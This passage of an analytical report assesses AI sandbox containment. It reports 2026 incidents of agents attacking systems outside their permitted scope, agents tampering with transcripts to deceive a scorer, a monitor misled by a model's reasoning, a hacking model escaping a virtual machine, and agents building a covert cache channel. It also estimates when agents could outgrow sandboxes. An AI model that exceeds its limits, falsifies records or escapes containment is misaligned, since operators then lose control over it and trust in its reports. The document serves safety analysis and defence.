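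### How far the transcripts can be trusted

Investigators infer an agent's motives partly from its chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while it works. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on other AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the attacking agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was.

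The investigators also had no access to the research model, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved under different circumstances. OpenAI chose the period they investigated and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

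At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of a way to do it. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scoring program, not people. That fits a concern with the score, but falsified transcripts would also mislead an operator who relies on them.

In July, Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude apparently believed the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

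Anthropic reached this view partly by resampling, which meant restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence, and comparing what it did next. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against the simulation should have made it stop. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but didn't meaningfully change its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

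In repeats of the unchanged transcript, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, to about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information. When the operator directly instructed the model that access was prohibited, the rate fell to zero.

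The results for Opus 4.7 suggest that it was careless about permission but willing to obey a clear rule. An AI with its own reasons to escape might ignore a notice, so this is some evidence against the motive the boxing argument assumed. The results also suggest an easy precaution, which is to state which systems are off limits, since none of the original instructions had done so.

Resampling also undermined one of Anthropic's more hopeful conclusions. In July, Anthropic had noted that its newest model stopped without prompting when it realized that its target was real. But when Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of repeats, so the single reassuring run was a poor guide to its usual behavior.

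### How often agents go beyond their limits

In September, AISI reported a test of agents' tendency to exceed their limits, run in a full simulation where attacks could not reach real systems. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. With its hacking filters off, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had requested the attacks, and the targets were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs.

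Anthropic built a simulation too, based on the Mythos 5 incident. The only solution to the task was outside the permitted scope, and Anthropic counted how often each model took a severely harmful action.

| Test | Model | What the testers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet, July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organizations | 8% |
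| AISI, simulation, September | GPT-6 Astra | A completed attack outside the task | 29.2% |
| AISI, simulation, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | A completed attack outside the task | 6.3% |
| Anthropic, simulation | Mythos 5 | A severely harmful action | About 80% |
| Anthropic, simulation | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | A severely harmful action | About 30% |

These numbers don't support a ranking of the two companies' models, because the tasks and the definitions of failure differ. Mythos 5's 80% comes from a task the model couldn't solve within the rules, so that figure measures what the model does once it has run out of permitted options. The rate across a normal mix of tasks would be lower.

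AISI's September figures also combine propensity with skill. They include an agent only if it both tried an attack and completed it, so they correspond to *a* × *s* in the earlier formula. GPT-6 Astra's rate is 4.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra may have tried more often or succeeded in more of its attempts. The combined figure is useful to an operator who wants to know the chance of harm, but the number of attempts would better show whether newer models are more inclined to break rules.

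GPT-6 Astra completed attacks at a higher rate than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain the improvement, because adding more exercises aimed at good behavior reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. The company remains cautious because its newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better on real systems, or they might convince themselves that those systems are simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

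The Hugging Face attack also shows a problem with treating any of these percentages as the chance of failure in each independent run. Once a few agents had found the message board, they passed their discoveries to hundreds of others. An agent that might never have attacked Hugging Face by itself could join an attack already under way, with working credentials and a list of jobs to do.

### Do hacking tests say anything about ordinary coding agents?

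Nearly all the agents in these cases had been told to hack something, and their testers had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. A skeptic could argue that we can learn little from these cases about a coding agent repairing a web page. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack computers, and its error is attacking the wrong ones.

The companies' evidence partly supports this. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. Anthropic considers the behavior in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling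 Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

A hundredfold reduction still leaves a risk for a company with many agents. If agents attacked other systems in 30% of test runs, the same reduction would leave a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 attacks in a million runs. This is not a forecast, because ordinary coding work should start from a much lower rate than a test full of impossible hacking tasks. But even with a large percentage reduction, we can't tell how much risk remains without knowing the starting rate.

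Production safeguards would not have caught everything. Anthropic found that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of Anthropic's three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that the attack was only a simulation. As far as Anthropic could tell, the model had not been trying to persuade the monitor. It had relied on the same bad argument itself.

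Tasks that had nothing to do with hacking provide better evidence against the skeptic. The agent that attacked OpenAI's package store on May 8 was completing a spreadsheet, and another agent took control of a machine to change the time on a post. Both examples come from training, where agents can receive rewards for such behavior and lack the safeguards in finished products. But they show that an agent can attack the system around it without being told to hack.

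The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. These include agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments and faking results. The total is hard to interpret because it combines very different behaviours, such as faking a result and escaping a sandbox. The incidents are a reason to expect more cases, but they can't be used to estimate a rate because nobody knows how many runs they came from.

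Anthropic's rate of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is less reassuring than it looks because the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not the task gave it a reason to look outside the sandbox. A more useful rate would cover only runs in which Claude had an open connection and no permitted way to finish the task. A coding agent can easily end up in that position, for example when a file is missing, a password has expired or the sandbox blocks a package the project needs.

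The skeptic is probably right that ordinary coding agents are much less likely than agents in a hacking test to break into another company. There is weaker evidence that they will respect a limit that prevents them from finishing a task. Operators can reduce the risk that agents will ignore such a limit by saying clearly which systems are off limits and by letting an agent report that a task is impossible without penalty. They also have to make sure the agent can stop. In the January incident, the Claude agent tried to give up eight times, and the test software kept it running.

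## At what capability level does each objection defeat a sandbox?

The capability an agent needs to escape a sandbox depends on how the sandbox is set up and supervised. The best current models can already escape a badly configured container, and users who are tired of permission prompts will approve almost anything. In one test, a model specialized in hacking broke out of a virtual machine. Nobody seems to have published a case of an agent escaping a computer with no network connection, though few people run capable agents on such computers.

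Early writers on boxing used general intelligence to judge when an AI could escape. Vinge thought a mind no cleverer than a human's could do it if it ran fast, and Yudkowsky worried about "transhuman" AI. But an AI's skills don't all improve together, so a single threshold isn't very useful.

### Uneven skills

Current models are better than most people at finding software flaws and worse at some things people find easy. METR (2026) reported in January that models can complete mathematics tasks about as long as the software tasks they can complete, but that when they operate a computer by looking at its screen, they can complete only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter. Newer models still struggle with judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff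 found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent with uneven skills might find a kernel flaw but then misjudge which of its actions will attract attention. Its overall intelligence matters less than whether it has the particular skills needed to escape.

Even for a single skill, the level at which a sandbox fails depends on how it is run and what it protects. An agent that can exploit published kernel flaws but can't find new ones could escape from a container whose owner installs updates once a month, but probably not from one whose owner installs them the same day. Even an unreliable attack may succeed if the owner lets the agent try it often enough. The agent may not need a flaw at all if a tired user is answering its permission prompts. That risk could be acceptable on a throwaway test machine, but not on one that shares a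 network with a hospital's patient records.

### A hacking model against a virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench left out hypervisors, so it couldn't show whether a virtual machine would stop a capable agent. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a small test of this. Dinaburg's employer, the security company Trail of Bits, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. He told an agent running on that model to break out of the virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox and read a file on the host.

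By his count, the agent escaped three times. The first was closer to a near miss, in which the agent used a recently published flaw in the host's kernel and crashed the computer. After he updated the kernel, the agent used flaws that other developers had already fixed, but his version of Linux did not yet have the fixes. He then rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the latest source code, with only the features he needed. The agent found several unpublished flaws and combined them to escape again. It worked for about 12 hours at a stretch with little guidance.

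This was one person's test on one computer. Dinaburg used an older version of Linux and had switched off some standard protections against processor flaws. The agent's program ran on the host, so the agent could probably learn more about the host than one running inside the virtual machine could. It could also download code and research papers, which a narrow allowlist would have prevented. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that a slimmer type of virtual machine provided "some containment", although weaknesses remained. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would escape from virtual machines in general, but it does show that installing every available update doesn't guarantee that a virtual machine will contain an agent.

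Agents on shared hardware can also pass information between virtual machines without breaking out of them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes an exercise, reported in October 2026, in which OpenAI asked agents in separate virtual machines to exchange secrets without a network or shared files. The agents did so through the processor the machines shared. Security researchers had demonstrated a similar channel in 2017. In most of OpenAI's tests, the company had pointed the agents to a channel or told them how to use it, and most of the channels were slow. Like other covert channels, this one needs a cooperating partner, which must be on the same physical computer.

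### Four objections, four kinds of sandbox

In the table below, a well-kept container is one that is configured correctly and updated promptly. Narrow network access means an allowlist of a few addresses. Confidence is high where several tests or incidents agree, medium where one good test or incident supports the verdict, and low where the verdict is based mainly on reasoning or an informal test.

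| Objection | Misconfigured container | Well-kept container | Virtual machine with narrow network access | Machine with no network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: the isolation has flaws | Binds now. Leading models exploit setup mistakes in nearly every trial. High confidence. | Binds for an agent that can exploit a kernel flaw before the owner installs the fix. OpenAI's agents did this in July. Medium confidence. | Binds for an agent that can find and combine unpublished flaws. Dinaburg's agent did, without a narrow allowlist. Low confidence. | No evidence. An agent might take over the machine but would still lack a connection to another. Low confidence. |
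| People: someone can open the box | Binds now if one user answers many prompts. Most testers approved a dangerous command. Medium confidence. | Binds now, for the same reason. Medium confidence. | Binds for an agent that can persuade an attentive administrator. Models out-persuade experts on other subjects. Low confidence. | No evidence. The closest is the AI-box experiment, in which a human played the AI. Low confidence. |
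| Openings: useful channels carry harm | Binds now. Even a careless agent can hand over harmful code. High confidence. | Binds now. Agents have planted files that trusted programs then ran outside the sandbox. High confidence. | Binds now. OpenAI's agents misused the package store they relied on. Medium confidence. | Binds for an agent that can hide a flaw from whoever reviews its work. People tend to skim long changes. Low confidence. |
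| Proof: nobody can show in advance that it will hold | Binds now. The setup mistake breaks the assumptions behind any proof. High confidence. | Binds now if a single escape would be intolerable. Tests can't rule out rare escapes. High confidence. | Binds now under the same condition. Medium confidence. | No evidence of a route that an inspection would miss, but no proof that none exists. Low confidence. |

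Capability makes the least difference to the proof objection. The operator of an ordinary container has no complete proof that it will hold, however capable the agent is. The force of the objection depends on whether the operator could tolerate an escape.

The openings objection also demands little hacking skill, even on a disconnected machine, because people still carry the agent's code out and run it.

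A well-kept container is no better than a misconfigured one against the people objection, because a user can approve a command that runs outside either. The virtual machine does better only if someone more attentive than that user controls its allowlist. If the same tired user keeps approving new addresses, the objection applies there too.

Greater hacking ability matters most for the software objection, because a better hacker can get through stronger isolation. Several organizations now measure that ability.

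### How long a hacking task can a model complete?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons for finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, which means it should succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

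In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't yet know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The test also has too few difficult tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

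AISI also has two simulated company networks, where an agent starts with some access and has to carry out a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. These networks are small and nobody defends them, so the results don't show how an agent would do against a company that was watching for intruders.

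Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a similar growth rate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded at three-hour tasks about half the time.

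### METR's horizons and their ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a broader range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and security, and gives horizons at 50% and 80% reliability. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer who doesn't already know the project could finish in two hours. This baseline suits the question of escape fairly well, because an agent often knows little about the computer outside its sandbox.

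METR's measurements also have a ceiling. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 take a person 8 hours or more. By May, METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. When models can do nearly all the tasks, results also depend more on how METR analyzes the data. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error, and the correction reduced some recent horizons by up to 20%. For a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months, that is about a month and a half of progress.

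In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Those figures are secondhand and don't show that a model could complete a week-long hacking task.

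### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI uses a threshold instead of a horizon. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unpublished flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

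GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. In expert-led tests, it found unpublished flaws in a well-protected web browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also started with an ordinary user's rights on a well-protected operating system and gained full administrator rights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release on September 3, with extra safeguards against harmful hacking.

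An agent can defeat a sandbox without reaching the Critical level, because Critical requires success against many hardened systems and the agent only has to escape the one it is in. The model in Dinaburg's test escaped a virtual machine in August, before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical. An operator who waited for a model to reach Critical before strengthening a weak sandbox would be too late.

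The classification also covers only what a model can do, not how often it would try. OpenAI tested how often models would try by giving them very hard or impossible hacking tasks that offered a forbidden shortcut through the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result seems hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that a pre-release version completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs. The difference in tasks may be the whole explanation, but Astra may also have recognized OpenAI's traps. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's newsletter review of OpenAI's November safety report, the next Astra model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI classed that model as Critical too.

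### When would an agent catch up with a sandbox?

Suppose, for illustration, that the fastest way out of a sandbox would take an expert 40 hours, and that an agent reliably completes hacking tasks that take an expert up to 5 hours. The agent's time horizon would have to double three times to reach 40 hours. That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, or 24 months if it doubles every 8 months.

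If the fastest escape takes an expert *H* hours, and the agent's horizon is *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, the horizon will reach *H* hours in *d* × log2(*H*/*h*) months. The table shows the result for a 40-hour escape.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | From a 5-hour horizon | From a 10-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November update, as relayed by Faisal | 11 months | 7 months |
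| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research | 17 months | 11 months |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 24 months | 16 months |

Five hours is a cautious starting point, since Mythos Preview completed every one of AISI's tasks that take an expert 8 hours or more.

Now suppose a setup mistake opens a half-hour route out of the same sandbox. The agent's horizon is already ten times longer than this escape requires, and at these growth rates it would have passed the half-hour mark 12 to 27 months ago. Half an hour is realistic, because Marchand and colleagues estimate that a professional would need anywhere from under ten minutes to two hours to exploit the setup mistakes in their benchmark. The owner of this sandbox would gain much more by checking its configuration than by making the 40-hour route harder.

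### Why the dates could be badly wrong

The time an expert needs for a task is a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent might therefore find a particular 40-hour escape a year before its horizon reaches 40 hours, or never find it, even after its horizon passes 40 hours. Expert time was also an imperfect guide in SandboxEscapeBench. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited a setup mistake in every counted trial, which experts estimated would take one to two hours, but never exploited several software flaws that they estimated would take between half an hour and two hours.

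The calculation also assumes that the agent must be reliable. AISI's 80% standard suits an employer who wants a job done, but an agent that can keep trying may need to succeed only once, which would bring the date forward. A larger token limit could also bring it forward, even without a new model.

No test supports the trend up to 40 hours of hacking, and AISI's longest task is less than a third of that length. When AISI left out any one model, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, three doublings would take 12 to 15 months. But that check can't show whether growth will continue at the same rate.

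Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He says internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts predicted. His criticism applies less to escapes than to research, because an agent usually knows whether it has reached a file or a server, which makes escaping similar to a benchmark task with a clear result. Escaping is more like messy real work if the agent also has to avoid attention or work out what matters on an unfamiliar network.

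If developers keep fixing a sandbox's flaws, the easiest escape may take more and more expert time. Suppose that time starts at 40 hours and doubles every 12 months, while the agent's horizon doubles every 4.7 months. The agent would then need about 23 months to catch up instead of 14, and it would never catch up if the sandbox improved as fast as the agent. But one newly published flaw could suddenly cut that time from 40 hours to one, so the time needed to escape is more likely to jump than to change smoothly.

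### Is the problem mainly bad engineering?

Some people in the industry think that talk of capability thresholds misses the point, because most sandboxes that failed were weak. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He recommends a public scoring system that rates the strength of each layer from 0 to 4:

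- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that the confined program can simply ignore it.
- 2 means that software enforces it and the program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in force.
- 4 means that the protected thing is not in the sandbox at all.

He gives OpenAI's network limit a 2 but says the company has publicly disclosed too little to score most of the other layers. He also notes that the system doesn't score what happens after a sandbox fails, such as how quickly someone can shut the agent down. The creators have scored 26 products almost entirely from documentation, so a high score may reflect thorough documentation more than a secure sandbox.

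There is a lot of evidence for this view. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments. OpenAI's case fits less well because its agents worked around restrictions. By September 26, the company had notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected them.

The view that these failures are engineering mistakes can easily become true by definition, since every exploited flaw is somebody's mistake. It is more useful as a claim that well-known precautions would have prevented the failure. That claim is true of the open internet connections at Irregular and partly true of OpenAI's package store. It poorly explains the third escape in Dinaburg's test, where the agent used unpublished flaws. His older version of Linux and disabled protections made his computer weaker than it could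 have been, but installing the available updates would not have fixed those flaws.

Some protections at the top of the scale work at any capability level. An agent can't steal a password from a sandbox that doesn't contain it, however clever the agent is. The scoring system also gives small virtual machines a 4, which seems too generous, because a virtual machine protects the host's files only as long as the agent can't exploit a flaw in its software.

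### How much time does containment buy?

Others expect capable agents to get through most sandboxes eventually, but value the delay. AISI describes a "critical window to build resilience" while the strongest models are still under some control. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of that delay. Each time a defender doubles the expert time that the quickest escape requires, the sandbox lasts one more doubling time, or roughly four to eight months at the growth rates above. A barrier that multiplies the required expert time by eight adds one to two years.

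This works only if the defender improves the weakest route. Making the kernel eight times harder to attack does not help if an agent can get out through a forgotten login. Operators also have to use the time gained, for example to remove passwords from projects or replace unmaintained software.

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that there is much time to gain. He thinks the leading American companies are at most a few months ahead, and that cheaper models with better surrounding software can match theirs. He calls export controls, mandatory kill switches, pauses in research and limits on who may use powerful models "futile". AISI provides some support for his estimate of the lead. It found that the gap in hacking ability between the leading models and those anyone can download had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured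 in 2025.

His argument concerns who can obtain a capable model, while a sandbox limits what a model can do. A company that confines its own coding agent still protects itself from that agent's mistakes, even if criminals have an equally capable model with no sandbox. But those criminals can shorten the sandbox's useful life by searching for flaws in it at their leisure and describing one in a planted instruction. Schneier concludes that defenders need access to the best models, which would also help them find such flaws first.

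### Could any evidence vouch for a box that holds a superintelligence?

The most pessimistic view is that a superintelligence would get out by a route that nobody has listed. The 2026 incidents are a weak version of this. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, argues that even controlled environments can contain unintended paths that a capable, persistent agent may find. OpenAI didn't expect its package store to become a message board, and models found four unexpected extra ways out of SandboxEscapeBench.

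In each of those cases, people had overlooked something that security experts already understood, such as a default password, a shared service or a known type of flaw. An expert with enough time could have listed them all. The pessimistic view concerns routes that no expert would think to list, perhaps because they depend on undiscovered physics or on an understanding of people that no human has. Vinge's comparison with a dog illustrates this, since a dog couldn't list the ways a person might open a locked door.

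Tests on current models can't settle whether a superintelligence could escape a disconnected machine. If a thousand of today's agents fail to get out, that shows only that none of them found a way, and their escapes from other sandboxes don't show that the disconnected machine has an unknown way out. A defender of boxes could reply that even a superintelligence has to obey physical limits, and that a machine with no network and very little output gives it few ways to act. That makes a disconnected machine a better choice than a container, but people would still have to decide what to do with the superintelligence's answers.

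This gap in the evidence matters most if an escape could be irreversible. A developer who wants to protect a project from a coding agent can reasonably rely on a tested sandbox with no passwords inside and a backup elsewhere, even though the sandbox's record would provide almost no evidence about how to hold a superintelligence.
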